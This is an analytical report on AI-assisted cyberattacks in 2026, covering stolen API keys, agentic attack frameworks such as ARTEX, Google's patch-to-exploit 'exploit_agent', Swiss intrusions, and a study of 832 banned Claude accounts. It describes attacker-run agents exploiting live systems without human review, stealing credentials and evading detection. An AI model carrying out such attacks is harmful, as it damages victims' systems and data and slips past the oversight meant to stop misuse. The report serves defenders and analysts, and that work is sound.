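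Next, it tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in about four days. The attacker could move this quickly partly because it had found one method that worked and only adjusted it slightly for each company. Anthropic does not say how many attempts succeeded. The attacker's stated goal was to access an unreleased Claude model, which it tried to do in more than a dozen ways without success.

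A person set the limits for each target, then several agents searched for weaknesses in parallel and retested what they found. A separate set of agents attacked web applications without supervision. These agents could exploit any flaw they discovered in live systems before anyone reviewed it, whereas GTG-1002's operators approved each exploit before its use.

### Why attackers steal access to AI

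An API key is a secret string that lets software use a service, such as a model, on the key owner's account. Anthropic says that criminals can sell a stolen key, use it to get computing power at the owner's expense, or hide their activity under the owner's name. In all these cases the keys came from Anthropic's customers, not from its own systems.

Demand for stolen AI accounts is growing. Google found that their average marketplace price more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that one group specialises in collecting login details for AI tools and selling them to other groups.

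*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes resellers that charge 70 to 90% less than the official price. Some open large numbers of accounts under false identities to collect free credits, which gives them access without stealing it from existing customers. They then send their buyers' requests through those accounts. One such service had nearly 900 active users. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but connected buyers to a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

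In August 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disclosed that attackers had used one of its API keys for three weeks. They consumed credits worth about $600,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. A model developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not lose that sum itself. Other victims were billed. Kirk mentions a software architect who found charges of $25,000 and an organisation whose charges reached nearly $1 million.

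What attackers do with this computing power is often unknown, but the ShinyHunters affiliates used some of it for further attacks. They used one victim's key for about three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain and continued to attack a non-profit organisation.

The third benefit of a stolen key is cover, which matters most to investigators. Activity on the key appears to come from a paying customer, possibly one with years of ordinary use. A hacktivist (GTG-50029) who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the attack traffic with the owners' legitimate requests. Banning the account stops this kind of misuse but also cuts off the victim, and identity checks on new customers don't prevent it. Providers probably miss some attacks made with stolen keys, so the published cases may overrepresent attackers who hid badly.

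Okta, a company that sells login security, examined stolen data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, which criminals had released as a free sample in August 2026. It found Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the machines, or about 7%. Of the 561 tokens it found, 164 had not yet expired. The sample also contained 24 working API keys for four other AI services.

Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens is misleading because its total includes general Google sign-ins, which were present on 4,144 machines and cover email and all of Google's other services. The 7% for Anthropic is a better guide to how often such malware captures access to a particular AI service. But that figure comes from one small sample that criminals gave away, and they may have kept the most valuable data to sell.

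### Has AI removed the skill gap?

Anthropic concludes from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." It argues that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals, and that the two now differ mainly in intent. It cites GTG-20006, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the hacktivist, all of whom attacked many victims in campaigns that Anthropic says would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier.

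There is good evidence that agents save attackers labour. Single operators handled dozens of victims in parallel, and agents searched more data than any person could read. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes a criminal group that used an AI coding assistant to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. Google's researchers, drawing on their own cases, say that AI lets such groups work at a scale more typical of larger, better-funded ones. But a small group can attack many organisations without matching the skill of an intelligence service.

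The cases are less convincing on skill, since none of the four groups was made up of obvious beginners. GTG-20006 probably works for an intelligence service. GTG-10007 included computing students with an interest in offensive hacking, at least one of whom had worked in the security industry. GTG-50020 had broken into hotel platforms before it turned to AI companies, and ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. The strongest support for Anthropic's view is that affiliates got into systems they did not understand. The French-speaking affiliate also carried out several breaches despite leaving some of their own servers and login details exposed, a mistake that a careful professional would try to avoid.

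To show that the gap between individuals and states has gone, Anthropic would also need to compare what these criminals can do with what states can do now. The Russian group combined custom malware, attacks on phones, access to hotel networks and a sustained interest in particular drone suppliers. Nothing Anthropic reports about the criminals matches that range. States can use agents too, so individuals may be reaching the level states had a few years ago while states move further ahead. A model also can't give an individual a government's money or protection from arrest.

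Anthropic also argues that sophistication no longer reveals who is behind an attack. This is a reasonable warning to investigators, but an attacker's methods can still help identify them. Anthropic relied partly on methods and choice of targets when it linked GTG-20006 to Russia.

Agranovich makes a more modest comparison in the post that Martin quotes. He likens AI to commercial spyware, which gave buyers state-grade abilities they could never have built themselves. Spyware made those buyers much more dangerous, but not equal to a major intelligence service. The evidence supports a similarly modest claim about AI, that it has greatly reduced the labour a large campaign requires, and probably some of the skill.

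Anthropic also acknowledges that none of the attacks depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. They relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices, exposed services and deceptive emails. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up these cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". As with GTG-1002, ordinary security measures should still work against most of them, but defenders have less time to respond. An organisation that reviews its security alerts the next morning will be too late to stop a theft that takes three hours.

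### Autonomy and harm

The agents' autonomy varied widely across the four operations. Anthropic puts GTG-20006 in the middle of the range because a person chose each target, although some of the group's routine jobs ran without anyone involved. It puts GTG-50014 and GTG-50020 at the most autonomous end, where agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision. GTG-10007's thirteen collection agents ran on a schedule with no human in the loop.

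How much an agent does alone is a poor guide to how much damage an operation causes. The collection agents in Changsha were among the most autonomous in these cases, but they gathered public documents. The sweep of thirty AI companies was also highly automated and failed to reach its main goal. The Russian group supervised its agents more closely, yet it stole hundreds of thousands of identity records and the email of several public bodies. Anthropic says that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises. However, the ShinyHunters affiliates caused serious harm with highly autonomous agents, so close supervision doesn't indicate a worse attack either. Severity depends more on what data the victim holds and what the attacker does with it.

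Autonomy has a stronger effect on the number of attacks. Anthropic argues that it lowers the cost of each one while leaving the possible reward largely unchanged. To use invented figures, if one attempt in twenty succeeds and earns the attacker $20,000, an attempt is worth $1,000 on average. An attacker motivated by money won't spend $5,000 on skilled labour for each attempt, but if an agent can do the work for $200, the attack becomes profitable. An attacker with a stolen API key may avoid paying the $200 as well.

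People can still be a bottleneck. In Anthropic's cases, they chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. An extortionist whose agents break into fifty companies in a week still has to decide which ones to threaten and negotiate with those that reply. An agent that only needs to collect and sell passwords leaves its operator with much less to do, so password theft may grow faster than extortion.

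## Publicly available attack frameworks and the automated attacks reported in autumn 2026

The GTG-1002 group built its own attack framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the operation. By autumn 2026, attackers could download such frameworks for free, with ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and CAIRN among the best known. That November, government agencies in the United States, Britain, Italy and Switzerland warned that attackers were using such frameworks in real intrusions. Google also reported a system that turned newly published software patches into attacks without human involvement.

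### What the frameworks are and who publishes them

Security agencies call these programs "agentic offensive frameworks". *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a notice published by Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026, says their agents look for weaknesses, choose attack tools, assess the results, and plan and carry out the next step. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, explains that an ARTEX user describes a goal in words and the agents turn it into commands, with little further human input. ARTEX works with almost any model, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek.

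Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described the frameworks as software for red teaming, in which testers imitate real attackers. It said people now use the software "beyond its defensive purpose". The agency named six frameworks, including CAIRN and PentAGI, and said ARTEX was getting the most attention (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

ARTEX has the best-documented history. Greig says it appeared on GitHub in August 2026, while Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, says July. Press reports identified the developer as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. On 8 October the developer said in a statement that malicious actors had abused the tool, and denied responsibility for their crimes. The developer also removed the code from GitHub, but by then other people had copies. In mid-November the FBI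 found modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition still in circulation.

The security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, gives a later count of 8,427 panels in data gathered between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer removed the code. The larger count covers almost six months, so the difference does not mean that use grew fivefold in a few weeks. Researchers and legitimate testers also run some of these panels. Still, removing the code did not stop ARTEX from spreading, and the publicity around the removal may even have helped it spread.

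The FBI found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, on installations that attackers controlled. Greig reports that the bureau attributed this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI see none of this use, which is why much of the evidence from autumn 2026 comes from victims, incident responders and the attackers' own servers.

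### The frameworks in real intrusions

Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces the FBI's alert of 13 November, which describes two large ARTEX cases. In one, financially motivated attackers stole about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, attackers compromised a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of the service's customers. The alert does not give the number of successful sign-ins. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state.

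Amazon found several groups with links to China using ARTEX to steal access to AI models. Anthropic and Okta described the same trade in stolen access, but here the agents also used the stolen keys to run the models they needed to search for more keys.

The European Commission is the most prominent reported victim, but the link to ARTEX is less direct. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed an "AI-generated cybercampaign" that the Commission had detected on 22 October. Regnier did not name a tool, but Politico reported that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' incident response team, had identified ARTEX. The incident reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, so the length of the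 disruption is a poor measure of what the agents achieved. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand.

Google saw CAIRN and PentAGI in activity directed at an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. It is unclear from that wording whether the attackers got in.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published one of the few cases with a count of failures. In a campaign it studied earlier in 2026, an attacker used an agent called Hermes with a DeepSeek model, alongside other coding agents and some manual work. When its first attempts failed, Hermes looked up known flaws and moved on to more valuable ones. According to IT Brew, the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, and Unit 42 could confirm success against only three. The true number may be higher. *Recent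 Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), published by Unit 42 in November, describes further campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools to attack several kinds of system.

Government agencies have reported many more cases, mostly without numbers. Italy's incident response team saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the bureau's warning from ARTEX to attack frameworks in general. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for all AI.)

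These agencies have no AI models to sell, so the suspicion of marketing that met Anthropic's GTG-1002 report applies much less to them. But they are not fully independent of the industry, since the FBI's alert relies partly on outside research, such as the Censys count.

### The exploit_agent system

On 16 November 2026, Google published an edition of its quarterly report on malicious uses of AI, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". It focuses on a system that Google named exploit_agent. The fullest news account is Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

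When a company fixes a flaw in its software, the fix shows where the flaw was. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can work out how to attack computers that still run the old one. Skilled people have long done this by hand. The exploit_agent system automated the process with several agents and a mix of commercial and locally run models. The agents watched widely used software for such fixes, and when one appeared, they identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and used it.

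Google found Russian-language comments in the code but did not name a group or a state. One comment was an instruction to enter API keys in a configuration file and not in a chat. It reads like advice from an AI assistant to the person who had asked for the file, so the attackers may not have written the comments themselves. A reply in Russian would still suggest that the user spoke Russian. Google's caution seems right, because language is easy to fake and is therefore weak evidence of who is behind an attack.

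Victim data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Lazzaroni (2026) writes more cautiously in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* of traces "suggesting" French targets. Neither account gives the number of sites breached. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a victim's network and installing web shells, small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. One script deleted rival attackers' web shells.

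### What changed between September and November

Otto reports that in November Google said it had "for the first time" identified attackers using AI tools to find and exploit flaws with no person taking part. Google's reports from earlier in 2026 described a gradual progression, and in one of them attackers were only beginning to show interest in building agentic tools. In May, Google described attackers using generative models on a large scale. According to Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), by September the company saw the most advanced attackers starting to move from simple prompting to agents.

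The September report already included the six-hour theft of login details, which the attacker started with a prompt and prewritten instructions, according to ITPro. With exploit_agent, the agents started work when a patch was published and went from studying the flaw to exploiting it without waiting for anyone. Agents had already done research and attacks separately, so what was new was that they moved from one to the other unattended.

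Otto describes the operation as running "end-to-end" with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Google's statement is narrower and covers only the discovery and exploitation of flaws, while Lazzaroni describes human intervention as "limited". People must at least have built or installed the system and supplied its API keys, and they probably chose which software to watch. It is unclear whether the scripts for passwords and web shells ran automatically or needed an operator.

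Whether Google's case is the first also depends on what one counts. GTG-50020's agents could already exploit flaws in live systems without prior review. The agents in Google's case also studied patches and wrote new exploits from them, but this was not obviously the first time that agents broke into something without approval. "For the first time" can only mean the first time that Google has seen. The attackers may have run the system for some time before Google found it, so the change in Google's reports does not show when attackers changed their behaviour.

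### Whether AI explains the rise in zero-days

Otto also reports Google figures showing that attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the high count. If exploited zero-days were discovered independently at a steady average of 11 a month, only about 0.2% of months would have 22 or more. But the discoveries are not independent, because one attacker may use several flaws together, and an investigation of that attack then reveals them all at once. A single month can therefore be high without any lasting change, and it would take several more such months to establish a trend.

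The count also depends on detection, since it includes a zero-day only when somebody notices the attack and recognises that the flaw was new. Defenders now use AI as well, and may be catching attacks they would have missed in 2025. Richard Horne, head of the British NCSC, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. This seems to conflict with Google's figures, although Horne's experts may have been looking at all flaws, not only zero-days.

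The totals also don't show how attackers found each flaw. An intelligence service may have discovered one by hand years ago or bought it from a broker. Researchers would need evidence about individual cases, such as an agent's logs on a captured server, to attribute the rise to AI.

The exploit_agent system cannot supply that evidence, because it starts work after the vendor has published a patch, when the flaw is no longer a zero-day. The default passwords and old vulnerabilities that ARTEX and similar frameworks exploit aren't zero-days either. Research like the Changsha group's is a better candidate, because it produced several confirmed zero-days. AI quite plausibly contributed to the August figure, given how much better models became at finding flaws during 2026, but the monthly totals can't show how much.

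### The five Swiss cases

In a notice of 24 November, the Swiss NCSC confirmed the country's first attacks with AI agents, which targeted companies and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. It did not say how many attacks there had been, but said the attackers had got into the victims' systems in every case it knew of.

Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave figures in an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five confirmed attacks, of which four succeeded. Three of the five were against infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded, so both attacks on other organisations must have succeeded.

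Neither the notice nor the interview explains why "every case" became four out of five. The agency may have learned of the failed attack after publishing the notice, which would make both statements correct.

Schütz said that there had been no major outages (Constantin, 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*). In Switzerland, critical infrastructure includes electricity, drinking water and telecommunications suppliers, but the agency has not said which kinds of operator the attackers reached. An intrusion into a water company's office email would count as an attack on critical infrastructure even if the attackers never reached the systems that control the pumps.

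Four out of five is a poor estimate of how often such attacks succeed, because organisations notice and report break-ins far more often than failed attempts, and some of the Swiss victims came forward voluntarily. In Unit 42's case, where the attempts could be counted, only three of more than 460 were confirmed successes.

The Swiss statements are good evidence that AI-assisted attacks reached real organisations, because the agency deals with victims directly. They are much weaker evidence of autonomy, because the notice says that the attackers acted "with the assistance of an AI agent" and used attack frameworks, but not which decisions people made or how investigators recognised the agents. It mentions ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI only as examples of available tools. The attackers' identity is unknown.

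The notice also states that the number of such agents accessible over the internet had almost doubled since October. That figure could refer to different programs or to running copies of the same few, but in both cases it measures the availability of agents rather than the number of attacks.

### Noise, broken exploits and old flaws

Attack frameworks send many requests in a short time and try one method after another, which security software can notice. The British NCSC therefore considers them easy to detect, but warns that future versions may do more to avoid detection. Some attackers may already be doing this. Investigators find conspicuous attacks more easily than quiet ones, so the reported cases probably make agents look clumsier than they are.

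Detection also helps little if nobody reacts in time. In some ARTEX intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The Italian agency adds that each action can look like normal traffic on its own, so defenders have to examine the origin, order and frequency of requests. The FBI therefore wants organisations to let software cut off stolen accounts and isolate affected machines immediately, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). This will sometimes lock out an innocent employee, but that usually does less harm than the theft of a database.

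Another weakness is the poor quality of AI-written exploits. On 21 October, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Google found that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

This episode shows that a model can produce something that looks like an exploit much more easily than one that works. It is weaker evidence about a system like exploit_agent, whose agents can try an exploit and learn from the result. Otto does not link the PHP exploits to that system, and the people who posted them may never have tested them. Attackers also need only one working exploit, which defenders may have to examine hundreds of false alarms to find.

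Most of the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses. The Swiss notice lists default or easily guessed passwords and known software flaws, and Schütz said that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. In its guidance, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

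Good practice now has to include installing updates faster, though. A flaw becomes "known" on the day its patch appears. If agents can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, a company that installs updates once a month is open to attack for most of that month. The Swiss agency now advises installing critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. Many organisations will find this hard because they test updates first to avoid breaking their own systems.

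The British NCSC and the FBI have written more than other agencies about the skill attackers need. The NCSC said the tools give agents no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain. The FBI said ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. These statements can both be true, because a framework can give a beginner capabilities that a competent attacker already had. But the FBI provides no comparison of beginners with and without ARTEX, and the identified users include state-backed groups, which were not beginners.

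### The argument over publishing attack frameworks

Defenders need these tools. The Swiss agency warns about attack frameworks and, in the same notice, tells companies to run regular penetration tests. A small company may not be able to afford a professional tester every few months, but it could run a free framework. If an agent can find a forgotten password in minutes, the company would do better to find it before an attacker does.

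Publication also helps defenders recognise the tools, because anyone can study open-source code and learn what traces it leaves. The Swiss agency and the FBI have shared signs of such attacks with potential victims. With a private system, defenders may know nothing until somebody finds the attackers' server, as happened with exploit_agent. Supporters of publication can also point out that capable attackers build their own frameworks anyway. GTG-1002 did, and Google saw another group with links to China building one, probably for espionage.

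Yet even the groups best able to build their own framework have found a public one useful. If Microsoft is right about the ConnectWise attack, state-backed hackers chose ARTEX. Less skilled attackers probably benefit more, because they could not have built a framework themselves.

Attackers also benefit more than defenders from the same framework. To benefit from it, a company has to know it exists, run it safely on its own systems, understand the results and fix the problems it finds. An organisation that leaves default passwords in place is unlikely to do all this. An attacker can run the framework against thousands of organisations and ignore the ones where it fails. David Chismon, one of the British NCSC's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

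The developer of ARTEX argued that the people who commit crimes with a tool are responsible for them. That is fair as a matter of legal blame, at least for a tool with honest uses. Releasing it may still have been unwise, because a publisher can foresee misuse without taking part in it, and the release could not be undone. Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne thought that the wide availability of such tools mattered more than the use of ARTEX itself, and the British agency likewise expects individual frameworks to appear and fall out of use.

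This makes the developer's decision before release the important one. A developer could give a new framework only to vetted testers, or give defenders a few months with it before publishing the code. The developer could also build in technical limits, though users can remove them from open-source software. The FBI counts the commercial edition of ARTEX among the reasons attackers can still get the tool, so charging money is not a substitute for vetting. But restricted release would tend to favour large security companies over the small organisations and independent researchers who gain most from free tools.

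The effect of a restriction depends on how many of ARTEX's users would have attacked with other tools, which nobody has measured. Delaying attacks by a few months could still be worthwhile if defenders used the time to fix the old weaknesses these frameworks rely on, but it is too late to restrict a framework as widely copied as ARTEX.

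## What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Guru and colleagues' June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts gives a broader view than the notable cases do, because it includes many unremarkable attackers. Most of the account holders used Claude to help write malware. Only a small minority used it to move through a network they had broken into, as GTG-1002 did.

### How the study worked

Anthropic banned the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity, after automated checks and its investigators found them. Guru and colleagues kept only the accounts with detailed records, so the sample is neither complete nor random.

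For each account, they summarized the user's activity, identified the attack techniques the summary described and matched these to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The edition they used grouped techniques under 14 aims, and the accounts covered all 14. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

That averages 16.7 observations per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques. An observation therefore seems to mean that an account used a technique at least once, so someone who wrote one phishing email would count the same as someone who wrote ten thousand. A single program can also involve several techniques. A password stealer that disguises itself, reads saved passwords and sends them to its owner would count as at least three.

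The counts also don't distinguish between techniques that Claude wrote code for and techniques it carried out as an agent, according to the *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches. That report used a slightly smaller version of the same data. An account that "used AI for lateral movement" may have let an agent move through a network, or may only have asked for a script that a person ran later.

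### The risk score

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers the user's intent and skill, their attempts to avoid detection and any other intelligence about them. Claude itself graded the skill from the user's prompts and use of tools.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how far the model could contribute to the harm and how risky the interface was. Claude Code and direct access through an API earn more points than the chat website because they can automate actions.
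- Impact (up to 30 points) covers the actual or possible consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors. This makes sense for estimating whether an attack will succeed, since an attack fails if one factor is missing. Guru and colleagues wanted to find the accounts that most deserved defenders' attention, and an account can deserve attention even when one factor is zero or unknown. The table shows the difference with two invented accounts.

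| Invented account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes working ransomware, no known victim | 30 | 28 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Sends a few clumsy scam emails | 10 | 8 | 6 | 24 | 480 |

Multiplication ranks the scammer first and gives the ransomware author a risk score of zero, even though the author may attack a hospital next week. Addition ranks the ransomware author first and also flags a beginner who means no harm but ends up with an exploit that can spread by itself.

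Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the sum does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also does not measure uplift, although they sometimes write as if it did. The study has no comparison with people working without Claude, and an expert who used Claude only to save time could still score highly.

### Mostly preparation

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
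| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or evading security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Lateral movement, exfiltration, gaining higher privileges and damage to the victim together made up less than 9% of all observations, and lateral movement alone made up 0.7%. The typical misuse in this sample was therefore much closer to ordinary programming help than the best-known cases are.

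Many attacks fail before the attacker gets in, so lateral movement would be uncommon even if every attacker had an agent ready for it. Anthropic may also have banned some users while they were still writing their malware. These figures therefore do not show that agents are of little use inside a network.

Others may have switched to a different model for the later stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of banned users who appeared to combine several models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. Someone who wrote malware with Claude and ran the intrusion with an open-weight model would appear in Anthropic's data only as a malware author.

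The tenfold gap between malware development and lateral movement accurately describes what Anthropic caught people doing with Claude, but it is a poor guide to how often successful intruders use AI once they are inside.

### The rise in risk scores

Guru and colleagues rated 33.5% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56.1% in the second. With 832 accounts, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Almost all the accounts in this group were rated medium, however. Verizon analysed a version of the data with 793 accounts, of which fewer than 1% were rated high or critical.

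The share of accounts above a threshold can also rise sharply when scores rise only a little. The threshold for medium risk was near the middle of the range of scores, since a third of accounts exceeded it in one six-month period and just over half in the other. A few extra points per account could have moved many accounts across it, so the 1.7-fold increase in this share does not mean that the average attacker became 1.7 times as dangerous.

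Guru and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to users who turned to AI for the most harmful activities, including lateral movement and stealing passwords from compromised systems. The techniques moved slightly in that direction. Observations of account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts, rose by 8.9% and those of automated exfiltration by 6.2%. Observations of building malware and other attack tools fell by 12% and those of phishing by 8.6%.

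These changes are small compared with the jump in risk ratings. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the early stages of an attack dominated throughout the year. Lateral movement can explain only part of the jump. If each half of the year had 416 accounts, a rise of 22.6 percentage points would be about 94 accounts, but only 54 used Claude for lateral movement in the whole year.

Something besides the choice of techniques probably also raised the scores. Better detection, which Guru and colleagues accept as a possible contributor, could have done so by catching more of the dangerous users and by giving investigators fuller records of each one. Clearer evidence of a user's intent or victims can raise their score even if their behavior hasn't changed.

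The study shows that the accounts Anthropic caught and documented became riskier by Anthropic's own measure. Because Anthropic selected these accounts and did not publish the total it chose them from, the study doesn't show whether attackers in general became riskier or more numerous. The reports from autumn 2026 are separate evidence that makes a real increase plausible.

### Why counting techniques reveals little

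Among the 832 accounts, an attacker's skill and the number of techniques they used were only weakly related to their risk score, although security teams often judge attackers by both. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, which means it accounts for about 7% of the variation in risk. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 after Guru and colleagues removed it from the score to avoid comparing it with itself.

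The number of techniques users employed was also only weakly related to their skill. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

The correlation between the number of techniques an account used and its risk is probably weaker in this sample than among all attackers. Someone who tried only one or two techniques was less likely to be caught and documented in detail unless those techniques were serious, so the sample is missing many narrow, harmless accounts that would have strengthened the correlation. The finding still holds for Anthropic's problem of deciding which of the attackers it has found to worry about most.

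Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. However, Guru and colleagues write that their scoring gives such techniques the highest risk weight, which may partly explain the link.

About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code. Most of these users wanted it to write malware, so the 80% figure does not show how many ran unattended attacks. Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk between users of Claude Code, the API and the chat website. This is odd because the risk score gives extra points for using Claude Code or the API. The extra points may be too few to matter, or the chat users in the sample may have scored higher on something else. Either way, the score is a poor test of whether the interface affects risk, because the interface is already part of the score.

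Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to what they call orchestration, meaning that an agent linked the stages of the attack and decided many of the steps itself. Orchestration may well be what made the campaign unusual, but the score can't prove it because none of its three parts measures orchestration separately. The group also needed full marks for intent and impact to get that score, and a state-backed group that broke into government networks would earn many of those points however it divided the work between people and agents.

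The argument about the MITRE catalogue is stronger because it does not depend on the sample or the score. ATT&CK lists techniques but not their order, their speed or who chose them. Suppose one user asks Claude for ten scripts over a month and runs each by hand, while another lets an agent run the same ten steps overnight. Both attacks would have the same list of techniques, but the second leaves defenders far less time to react.

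All 13,873 observations fitted the existing categories because the researchers could count only what had a category. The catalogue may therefore be incomplete, and the AI techniques that MITRE added in October 2026 may fill some of the gaps. A future study would still need to record how long each attack took and which decisions a person made.

### Breach data from Verizon

The figures Verizon took from Anthropic can't confirm the study, because they come from the same accounts. But Verizon's analysts also counted how many known malicious programs and hacking tools already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. The analysts concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers do familiar things faster and on a larger scale.

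This agrees with the cases Anthropic published in September, in which agents relied on known methods. However, attackers can still evade detection by rebuilding familiar malware until security products no longer recognise it, as GTG-20006 did. Verizon's analysts warned that rapid progress in AI might make their assessment obsolete before they published it.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) also provides independent evidence, drawn from incident data from almost a hundred organisations, including incident responders, police forces and insurers. The report covers more than 22,000 breaches, mostly from 2025. These data do not depend on which model an attacker used, but they seldom show whether the attacker used a model at all.

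Phishing made up 44% of the initial access techniques that attackers used Claude for, but only 16% of breaches in Verizon's own data began with phishing, the same share as a year earlier. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing against organisations more successful, even if it helps weaker groups write better English. That is reasonable, although the number of phishing attacks could have risen without changing the share if other kinds of breach grew equally fast.

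More worryingly, exploiting software flaws made up 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for first access, and the share of breaches that began this way rose from 20% to 31% in a year. Verizon's press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), links the rise to attackers using AI to exploit known flaws within hours.

The breach data do not establish that link. The typical organisation had 16 flaws to fix from the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, up from 11 the year before, and the median time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43. Either change would have helped attackers even without AI. Verizon also began collecting more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which may have changed the mix of breaches in its data.

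### Figures from Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI has not published a count comparable to Anthropic's. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), contains case studies of how people used ChatGPT, mostly for scams and covert influence campaigns, but no percentages for each type of use.

Microsoft bases its overall assessment on what it sees across its customers' systems. In *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), published in April, Microsoft wrote that a person was typically still involved in AI-assisted attacks and that autonomous agents were not running whole campaigns. In November, Microsoft (2026) similarly wrote in a summary of its annual Digital Defense Report that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity remained low, without giving a figure, and that people still gave meaningful direction in most complex intrusions.

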